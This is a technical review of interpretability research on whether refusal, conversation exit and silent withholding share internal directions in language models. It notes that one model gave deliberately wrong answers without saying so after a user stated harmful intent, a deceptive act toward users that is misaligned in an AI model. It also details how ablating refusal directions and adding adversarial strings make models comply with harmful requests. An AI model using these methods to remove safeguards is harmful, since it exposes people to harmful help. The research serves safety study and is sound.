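# Whether refusal, exit and harm-avoidance share internal representations in language models

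## What is being compared, and what sharing a representation would mean

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants to help with ordinary requests and to hold back from harmful ones. A model can hold back by refusing, by ending the conversation if it has a means of doing so, or by giving a reply that looks helpful but is useless for the harmful purpose. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that accompany some of these behaviours, and have changed the behaviours by strengthening or erasing the patterns. It is less clear whether the behaviours depend on the same patterns. If they do, an alteration that removes refusal should also weaken the others; otherwise, a model that no longer refuses might still end the conversation or give a wrong answer without saying so.

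### One request, three behaviours

A user might write that they want to make a neighbour's dog ill, then ask which of two common foods, A or B, is poisonous to dogs. The request is harmful because of its stated purpose, since any pet-care leaflet has the answer.

The model may reply that it will not help anyone hurt an animal. This is refusal, which means declining to do what the user asked. It may instead close the chat with a tool like the one Anthropic has built into some Claude models. This is exit, which means choosing to leave a conversation by a means that someone has given the model. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) calls it "bail". The model may also name the harmless food and give no sign that the answer is wrong. This is withholding, which means giving a wrong or empty answer in place of a harmful correct one without saying so. *Circuits Updates* (Goel,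 Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this on two-option questions that followed a statement of harmful intent. Finally, the model may start talking about how to settle a quarrel over barking. This is deflection, also known as soft refusal, which means changing the subject or the framing and leaving the request unmet without openly declining it.

Harm-avoidance covers any behaviour that keeps the model from contributing to harm, so it overlaps with refusal and exit. Many refusals are harm-avoidance, but a model may also decline to book a flight because it has no way to book one, or leave a conversation because it was insulted. Because of this overlap, it is most useful to compare refusal with withholding and deflection, the forms of harm-avoidance in which the model never openly declines.

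Researchers define refusal differently. Ensign and colleagues include implicit refusals, such as steering the dialogue away from what the user wants. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A deflection that contains no such phrase is a refusal only under the broader definition, so a finding about what happens "without refusal" can depend on which definition is used.

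### Directions, and how researchers change them

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then through a small network that works on each position separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it in turn.

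A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow along which some property or behaviour varies. The standard way to find one is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, averages each set and subtracts:

r = mean(x over refused or harmful requests) − mean(x over accepted requests)

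Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one candidate for every layer and every token position after the user's instruction, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate prompts. In 13 open models, erasing that one direction largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

Adding a direction is steering, and erasing it is ablation. With r scaled to length one, they are

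x' = x + αr  (steering)

x' = x − (x·r)r  (ablation)

where α sets the strength of the push and x·r, the dot product, measures how far the activation x extends along r. In two dimensions, with x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering moves every activation by the same amount. Ablation takes away whatever lies along r, and has no effect on an activation with nothing there.

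Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In high-dimensional spaces, two random directions are usually close to right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine has a typical size of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, and describes the two as near-orthogonal. That description is accurate, but 0.16 is still several times what chance would produce.

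Researchers can examine activations in finer detail with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a very large stock. These components are called features, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, an activation of 2,048 numbers becomes a combination of 50 features from a stock of 32,768. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active or the words it makes more likely.

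### Four tests of sharing

The claim that refusal and exit share a representation can mean four things, each with a different test. From weakest to strongest, they are: that the directions for the two behaviours are similar, that the same features make up both, that activity along one behaviour's direction predicts the other behaviour, and that changing activity along one direction changes the other behaviour.

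**Similar geometry.** This test needs only the two directions and their cosine, but the result is easy to misread. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. These values may not indicate partial sharing, because most of the directions came from subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts. If two kinds of refused request lie as far from each other as from the harmless pool, the three sets form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions is exactly 0.5.

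A low cosine is also weak evidence that two directions affect behavior differently. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) reports a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, yet adding either one makes the model refuse.

Two studies have measured how well cosines predict the effects of steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards each of seven behaviours, including refusal, and measured the effect on the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29 with signs kept and 0.04 for sizes alone, so cosine weakly predicted which way a behaviour would change and barely predicted by how much. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did the same for 67 behaviours in three models and found that raw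 cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering towards one behaviour affected the others. Cosine predicts these effects poorly partly because the cosine of A with B equals that of B with A, while the effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction also showed no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal.

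**Shared features.** Two directions at a wide angle may still combine many of the same features in different proportions, which their cosine similarity cannot show. Joad and colleagues looked for shared features at the token just before the reply. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered, then compared the top of each list. A few features recurred across the lists, while many others were tied to particular topics or styles of refusing.

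This leaves open whether the model uses the common features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* reports that many features line up with a small model's refusal direction, but it traces the causal effect to just one, which promotes the opening word of the refusal. Overlap among the others would have been weak evidence of a shared representation. Failing to find common features is also weak evidence against one, because the autoencoder's set of features is incomplete. Goel and colleagues found that the part of the activation their features failed to capture also interacted with the refusal feature they studied.

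**Prediction.** The researcher computes x·r, the reading along the refusal direction, for many conversations and checks whether it separates those the model leaves from those it stays in. If it does, information about leaving is available along the refusal direction, but the model may not use it there. For example, harmful content could raise the reading and separately raise the chance of an exit. If the reading doesn't separate the conversations, the researcher may have taken it at the wrong token. Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, only a few tokens later.

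Predictions of steering effects improve when they account for the layers between the steering and the readout. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a linear map from the layer where they would steer to a later layer where they could read off the target behaviour. Among the effects this method ranked strongest, it predicted the sign correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

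**Intervention.** The strongest test is to add or ablate the refusal direction and count exits, then add or ablate the exit direction and count refusals. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses a version of this test that removes several directions for one behaviour at once and measures how much the model's preference between options shifts on another behaviour. Both halves of the test are necessary. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three reasons for declining to answer (an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and an unsafe request) and finds that intervening on one kind of abstention affects the others unequally.

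A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so the test also needs controls. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved behaviour scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant cross-effect was 0.20 to 0.25. Raj also used a stricter control, scaling random directions until they disrupted unrelated text as much as the real direction did. These scaled directions barely changed the target behaviour.

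Intervening on a direction can show that it influences a behaviour, but not at what stage. Suppose a model detects harm once, and separate steps then determine whether it refuses and whether it leaves. Pushing along the harmfulness direction would change both behaviours, and pushing along the refusal direction would change only refusal. The behaviours would share an input but not a decision step. If ablating the refusal direction reduced exits, the cause could be a shared decision step, or the model could tend to leave when its own refusal is already in its context. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes only refusal and another changes only exit. A single null result is much weaker evidence, since the intervention may have been too small.

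### How much one ablation takes from another direction

Ablating the refusal direction also removes part of any other direction that is not orthogonal to it. Suppose the refusal direction r and another direction s are unit vectors with cosine similarity c. Ablating r turns s into s − cr, whose squared length is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so s keeps √(1 − c²) of its length.

| Cosine between the directions | Share of the other direction left after ablation |
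|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

Ablating a refusal direction removes at least half the length of the exit direction only if the cosine between the two is about 0.87 or higher. At a cosine of 0.25, it removes 3%, so if exits collapsed after the ablation, that loss would be a poor explanation.

The table describes directions, but the model works with activations. An activation with a large reading along the refusal direction r can lose much of its reading along s even when the overlap c is small, because ablating r lowers the reading along s by c times the reading along r. For example, if an activation reads 10 along r and 4 along s, and c is 0.25, its reading along s falls from 4 to 1.5, even though 97% of the direction s is intact.

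Two directions with a cosine of exactly zero are not necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them. Ablating r leaves the reading along s unchanged at that layer. But a unit in a later layer might, for example, add the two readings and switch on only when the sum exceeds 1. If both readings are 0.7, the unit is on, and ablating either direction switches it off.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found interference of this kind in real models. They searched for a second refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions and tracked the other through the layers. In the later layers, ablating either direction changed how strongly the other was present. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions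 meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

### Harm as a common cause

Refusals, exits and quiet withholding are hard to compare mainly because harmful requests provoke all three. If a researcher subtracts a model's average activations in conversations it stayed in from those in conversations it left, the resulting direction will mostly reflect the difference between harmless and harmful requests. A refusal direction computed the same way has the same problem, so the two directions will look alike even if the model represents refusal and exit differently.

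A toy calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose activations contain three components of equal size, at right angles to one another: one present when the request is harmful, one when the model refuses, and one when it leaves. Half the requests are harmful. The model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. It leaves at the same rates, and for a given level of harmfulness the two choices are independent. The difference in means for refusal then contains the whole refusal component, 0.8 of the harm component and 0.64 of the exit component. The difference in means for exit contains the whole exit component, 0.8 of the harm component and 0.64 of the refusal component. The cosine between these two directions is 0.94, even though refusing and leaving are related in this model only through the harmfulness of the request.

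Computing both directions from harmful requests alone brings the cosine down to zero. If the sample mixes harmful and harmless requests, the researcher can at least hold the other behaviour fixed, which takes a two-by-two design:

| | Model stays | Model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Model complies** | Helps and carries on | Helps, then leaves (a no-refusal exit) |
| **Model refuses** | Declines and carries on | Declines, then leaves |

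The exit direction is now the mean activation where the model left minus the mean where it stayed, using only conversations in which it complied. The refusal direction is the mean where it refused minus the mean where it complied, using only conversations in which it stayed. In the toy model, this lowers the cosine between the two directions from 0.94 to 0.19. The remaining similarity comes from harm, which still varies within each group.

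*What drives LLM bail? A small Mech Interp study* applies this design to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. The model responded to a harmful request, and then a message paused the conversation and asked whether it wanted to continue or leave. The study filled the table with about 16,000 such runs. The prompts came from BailBench, a test set by Ensign and colleagues in which 1,460 of 1,630 prompts concern harm. The presence of harm therefore hardly varied, though its severity surely did. The two directions were still partly mixed, and steering along either one changed both behaviours. Differences in severity could explain some of this. The design could too, because both subtractions use the group in which the model complied and stayed, so any oddity of that group affects both directions.

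The study also took both readings at the end of the pause message, when the model's answer was already in the text. A refusal direction from that point may reflect the refusal in the text more than the decision to refuse.

Testing for withholding requires a different experimental design, because a wrong answer counts as withholding only if the model would otherwise have given the right one. To vary the harm without changing the subject matter, Goel and colleagues kept each question the same and added or removed only the statement of harmful intent before it. This design does not separate withholding from refusal. Separating them requires intervening on the features associated with refusing.

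## The refusal direction and the kinds of refusal it controls

Refusal may not be a single behaviour with a single representation, which would make it harder to compare with exit or withholding. There was good evidence in 2024 that refusal was this simple, and later studies have mostly reproduced the basic measurement. But they have also found more refusal directions, models in which one direction is not enough to control refusal, and kinds of refusal that the original direction barely affects.

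### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions from four public test sets with harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then selected a direction that, on 64 further prompts, stopped refusals of harmful instructions when ablated, caused refusals of harmless ones when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. Only this selection step tied the direction to refusal, because the original comparison was of harmful with harmless instructions rather than refused with accepted ones.

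The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unaltered, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A reply without "I'm sorry" can still be harmless, so a second model, Llama Guard 2, also classified each reply as safe or unsafe. It flagged more replies as unsafe after ablation. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused a harmless request to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

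Other abilities barely changed. On standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, all but two of the models stayed within the 99% confidence interval of their original scores. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggested that this was because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

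They also studied nonsense strings that, when added to a harmful request, make a model comply without any ablation. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the user's instruction, but shifted to the string when it was present. This is evidence from one string in one small model, but it suggests that the direction is involved in refusal even when nobody intervenes on it.

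Two Llama 2 models could still avoid harm without the refusal direction, which fits less well with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. With that direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied harmfully with 79.9% of 159 requests from HarmBench, another test set, when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the rate was 22.6%. For Llama 2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The rates for Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, hardly changed. After further tests, Arditi and colleagues doubted that the wording of the prompt explained the whole difference.

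Arditi and colleagues presented their results as proof that such a direction exists, but did not settle what it represents. They wrote that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Many directions with the same effect

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by their effects, rather than computing a difference in means from two sets of prompts. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding more of it steadily raised the chance of refusal, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They did this in seven Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the new directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the differences in means, with smaller side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA when unaltered, 52.8 after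 ablation of the difference in means and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised direction. A good part of the lost truthfulness therefore probably came from removing other content in the original direction, rather than from the loss of refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from several directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and contains every combination

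r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0.

With two perpendicular starting directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Every direction in the cone, including its two edges, must control refusal. Combinations with negative weights are excluded because they would point partly against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of several dimensions, so the 2024 direction is one of infinitely many that control refusal.

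Removing one direction can stop refusal even when the cone is large. If every direction in a three-dimensional cone controls refusal, ablating any one of them is enough. The cone's size measures how many ways there are to control refusal. The search was also biased towards directions that reproduce the old one's effects, because its target replies came from the model with the old direction ablated or added.

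Refusal vectors with little in common can steer a model through largely the same connections between its components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one a difference in means and two obtained by training. Their pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, a subnetwork of about a tenth of the connections was enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. For any two vectors, roughly 90% or more of the smaller subnetwork lay inside the larger. The subnetwork found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random subnetwork twice the size carried less than 10%.

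The vectors also agreed on a small set of important dimensions, and Cheng and colleagues could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. Two vectors with a low cosine similarity over thousands of entries can therefore still agree on the small share that produces most of the effect. This result explains why different methods find equivalent directions, but it does not show that different kinds of refusal use the same internal mechanism, because all three vectors targeted refusals of harmful requests.

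### When one direction is not enough

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions at which control stops improving, both for causing the behaviour and for suppressing it. For refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, that number was one. A single direction suppressed these refusals even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. This differs from the Llama 2 result, where a safety prompt had a large effect.

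Ablation has worked less well on newer and larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) measured how often four sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, gave harmful help after ablation. The middle column below shows the results of ablating a difference-in-means direction, and the last column shows the results of ablating five directions found with the paper's own method.

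| Model | Unaltered | One direction ablated | Five directions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Ablating up to ten random directions changed nothing in the 8B and 14B models. In the smallest model, ablating random directions raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45%, so some of that model's increase in the table may reflect general disruption.

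Size can't be the only explanation, since a single direction gave 78% harmful compliance in the much larger Qwen 72B in 2024. Reasoning and newer safety training are other candidates. The number of directions also depends on the method used to find them. In Qwen3 8B, five directions gave 34%, 37% or 73% compliance, depending on which method Winninger used. In the 14B model, no method got past 19%. The methods seem to have missed the right directions, so this result probably doesn't show how many there are.

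A low score after ablation is also ambiguous, because a reply counted only if it contained harmful information. The model may still be refusing, the ablation may have damaged it, or it may be avoiding harm in some other way. Winninger asks how to grade a reply that explains how to make a bomb but names soap as the main ingredient. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether these models decide to refuse before writing the chain or during it. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline, sampled five chains of thought for each, and then sampled five replies to each chain. In all four models, replies to the same chain varied less than replies to different chains for the same request.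 The two would have varied equally if the models had decided beforehand. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was written, with replies to the same chain having an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

For requests where the chain of thought determined whether the model complied, the researchers then cut the chain off after each sentence and let the model continue. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the first sentence was often enough to determine the outcome. For one request about identity theft, average compliance was 0.98 when the model began by wondering how someone might do it and 0.00 when it began by remarking that someone was asking. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, settled on compliance or refusal more gradually.

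Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions for these models, using requests the models consistently refused and requests they consistently answered. Ablating these directions raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on benign reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. If exit or withholding changed after such an ablation, the reason might therefore be that the model had become worse at following the conversation.

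### Eleven reasons to decline

Nearly all the refusals discussed so far were responses to harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of request from four public datasets. Five of the safety and policy categories cover general harm, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice, and a sixth, from a dataset called CoCoNot, covers safety concerns. CoCoNot also supplied four categories unrelated to safety: requests for things the model cannot do, such as listening to a recording, requests that treat it as human, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer.

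The last category is misleadingly labeled "over-refusal". It comes from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers took the requests meant to be refused from the dangerous part, so this is another safety direction.

In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, a difference in means was computed for each category from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless prompts.

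The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions may reflect only their shared harmless pool, so the highest and lowest cosines are more informative. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, and 0.13 between those for general harm and incomplete requests. If the latter two directions are equally long, those two groups of requests are about 1.3 times as far from each other as either is from the harmless pool. Repeated samples from one category gave directions with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the low cosine. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for the four CoCoNot categories unrelated to safety.

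The angles are unlikely to reflect a simple difference in topic rather than in the reason for refusing, because every category covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts to call for a different kind of refusal while keeping their topic, then steered Gemma with the new directions. Only one of the six rewrites clearly worked. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and the other two rewrites had no effect.

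The test set had 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and was built so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. At the main steering strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob shared by all the directions. But when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions have little room to differ. At 30% of that strength, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% for several of the non-safety directions to 82% for the advice direction. The researchers acknowledge that the near-identical behaviour appears in the limit of strong steering. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where it left refusals at about their starting rate of 50%.

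The directions differed more in what the model said when it refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it could not understand the question. Along the unsupported-request direction it said it had no body, and along the general-harm direction it said stealing is illegal and immoral. The link between direction and style varies between models. Under the human-like direction, all of Gemma's classified refusals cited the model's nature or abilities, while Llama's most often cited safety, at 48%.

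The table gives the percentage of refused requests that each model stopped refusing after a direction was ablated. The test requests came from all 11 categories.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| XSTest ("over-refusal") | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treating the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
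| Indeterminate questions | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Direction published as "mixed" | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Equal shares of all 11, mean of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

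The study's main text describes the "mixed" direction as a sample from all 11 categories and presents its success as evidence of a shared core, but the detailed results in the appendix contradict that description. The 87.1% for Qwen is for a direction computed from one safety dataset, WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma are for the best of five samples from a pool filtered for clear-cut refusals. The directions in the last row did draw equally on all 11 categories, but their results varied widely, from 16.8% to 63.8% in Qwen. The appendix also gives different figures for the XSTest direction, including 91.8% in Qwen. Llama was tested on requests that a Qwen model had refused, so it may have answered some of them without any ablation, which would inflate its percentages.

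In many cases, ablating a direction did not remove even the kind of refusal it was computed from. In Gemma, ablating the advice direction changed 0.0% of refusals in a pool that drew on every category, including advice. These cases cannot show whether other refusals depend on the direction, although Joad and colleagues read the low figures as poor transfer from one kind of refusal to another. Together with the steering results, these rows show that a direction can be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

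Joad and colleagues also report in the text that ablating "the safety-derived direction" sharply reduces safety refusals. In Gemma, these fell to zero for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, while 34–45% of refusals remained in the four non-safety categories. The direction cannot be the general-harm direction in the table, because ablating that one changed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The paper does not specify which direction was used, but the closest match is the one computed from WildGuardMix alone. Ablating it removed 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals and 25.0% of its other refusals.

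So the two claims are compatible, but only because they concern different directions. It is unclear why ablating one does almost nothing while ablating the other removes most refusals, since the general-harm direction also came from WildGuardMix, and repeated samples from that dataset gave directions with an average cosine of 0.98. Until someone explains this difference, a weak result from ablating a single direction should be treated as weak evidence.

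The correction strengthens one piece of evidence for shared representations. A direction computed only from harmful requests removed 75.7% of non-safety refusals in Qwen, 53.3% in Llama and 25.0% in Gemma. Refusals for different reasons therefore overlap, but the amount of overlap varies widely between models.

Joad and colleagues also measured how far their rankings of sparse autoencoder features overlapped across 11 categories. Gemma's autoencoders had 16,384 features at each layer. Of the top 1,000 in each category's list, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This may overstate how much the categories share, because only a limited number of features are ever active at a single token position. If fewer than 1,000 of them separated the two groups, ties would have filled the rest of every list, perhaps with the same features. The steering result is more persuasive,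 because adding the average direction of ten top features pushed Gemma towards refusing everything, while random features had much weaker effects.

Some shared features received different labels in different datasets. One was labeled "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests beyond the model's abilities. GPT-4 wrote these labels after reading the prompts that activated the feature most, so a feature that responds to anything the model is about to decline would get a label that depends on which requests the dataset contained. Such a feature would be a good candidate for something all refusals have in common.

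A less prominent result in the same study may be the most informative about what the standard refusal direction measures. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and the direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmless requests should contain whatever is specific to refusing, with much less information about harm. Its cosine similarity with the standard direction, which runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, was only about 0.12.

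Suppose the usual refusal direction is the sum of a harm component and a refusal component at right angles, and the direction for mistaken refusals has only the refusal component. A cosine of 0.12 between the two directions then implies that the harm component is about eight times as long as the refusal component. This estimate is rough, because the cosine was 0.39 with XSTest as the reference, which lowers the ratio to a little over two, and the direction for mistaken refusals varied between datasets. Still, the usual refusal direction may mostly represent the model's recognition of harm.

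### Not knowing and not being willing

The categories above came from datasets that differ in style as well as in the reason for refusing. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed much of the difference in style by writing prompts in matched groups of four. In one group, two prompts ask how to find the phone number of a character from a novel, which the model cannot know, and of a woman who lives in the user's building, which it should not help with. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers kept 213 groups in which all six test models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three as released and three with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

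Subtracting each control from its own refused question gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction. The two do not share a pool of harmless prompts, so a common baseline cannot inflate their cosine. It was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, and two newer models and a second set of prompts gave similar values. Son and colleagues also report that each direction's projection onto a common one was 0.92 to 0.95, but this is the same finding in another form. Two unit vectors with cosine c each project onto the line midway between them with length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

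The directions were less interchangeable as predictors. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Differences between the two kinds of refusal became pronounced in the last layers, where the common direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two directions separated words about what is currently available from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

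Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Their steering results are consistent with this. Adding either direction increased refusals, though only weakly in Gemma. In the examples they show, the part of each direction specific to its kind of refusal changed the reason given.

The overlap may also come partly from how the questions were written. The knowledge questions copied the form of the safety questions, so many of them also sound sensitive. For example, one asks for a fictional person's phone number, while its control asks about a public library. The knowledge direction may therefore contain some sensitivity to privacy or danger, which would raise the cosine and could help explain why the safety classifier transferred so well. The study also added the directions but did not ablate them, so it has not shown that knowledge refusals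 depend on the component they share with safety refusals.

### Refusing on instruction

A model can also refuse because someone has told it to. Wang and colleagues asked models harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, and instructed them to refuse every request. The models declined in much the same words as they use for harmful requests. Ablating the directions for safety refusals had been effective at stopping refusals of harmful requests, but it did little to stop these instructed refusals.

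The researchers then tried to find directions for this more general kind of refusal by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. They extracted up to five directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating them was ineffective in every setting, including on plain harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, it altered refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. A simpler explanation is their choice of token. They read the activations at the end of a finished reply, where a direction may represent the fact that the text contains a refusal. Ablating such a direction need not affect whether the model refuses in the first place.

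This objection does not apply to the first result, because the safety directions worked on harmful requests in the same two models. Refusing on instruction is arguably a form of obedience, so it makes sense that models would still do it after the removal of a direction derived from harmful requests.

### How far refusal is one thing

These findings are consistent with the idea that models refuse for separate reasons, such as harm, missing knowledge or an explicit instruction, but that the same later steps produce the apology. Strong steering along the direction for almost any reason would trigger these shared steps, which would explain why unrelated directions all make a model refuse. Ablating the direction for one reason would leave refusals for other reasons in place, as happened with instructed refusals and most of Gemma's non-safety refusals. Qwen 7B fits less well, because ablating a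 direction derived from harmful requests removed three-quarters of its other refusals. In that model, the direction probably includes part of the shared steps.

If this is right, exit and withholding should be compared with refusals of harmful requests, because those refusals behave almost like one thing in most chat models of moderate size, and withholding is by definition a response to harm. Before a direction is used for the comparison, ablating it should be shown to stop the refusals it came from, a test that most single-category directions failed in Gemma. Otherwise, exits that continue after the ablation are not evidence about whether exit and refusal are separate. Steering is a weaker test. If adding an exit direction made a model refuse, that would not show that exit and refusal are the same, because a direction computed from incomplete questions can also make a model refuse to help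 with a theft.

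## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual refusal direction may mostly represent the recognition of harm. If that recognition is separate from the decision to refuse, exit and withholding could also depend on it, even in a model that no longer refuses.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in encoded form, gives two possible causes for a drop in refusals. The model may no longer represent the harm, or it may represent the harm but not use that representation when deciding whether to refuse. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these cases, which need different fixes. A model that has lost the representation needs more or better safety training data, while a model that ignores it needs a repair to how it decides to refuse. The researchers tried to tell the cases apart from the model's activations, but withdrew the attempt.

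### Two tokens, two readings

Before a chat model receives a user's instruction, software wraps it in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after it. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, models refused harmful instructions much less often. This suggested that part of the decision to refuse forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction.

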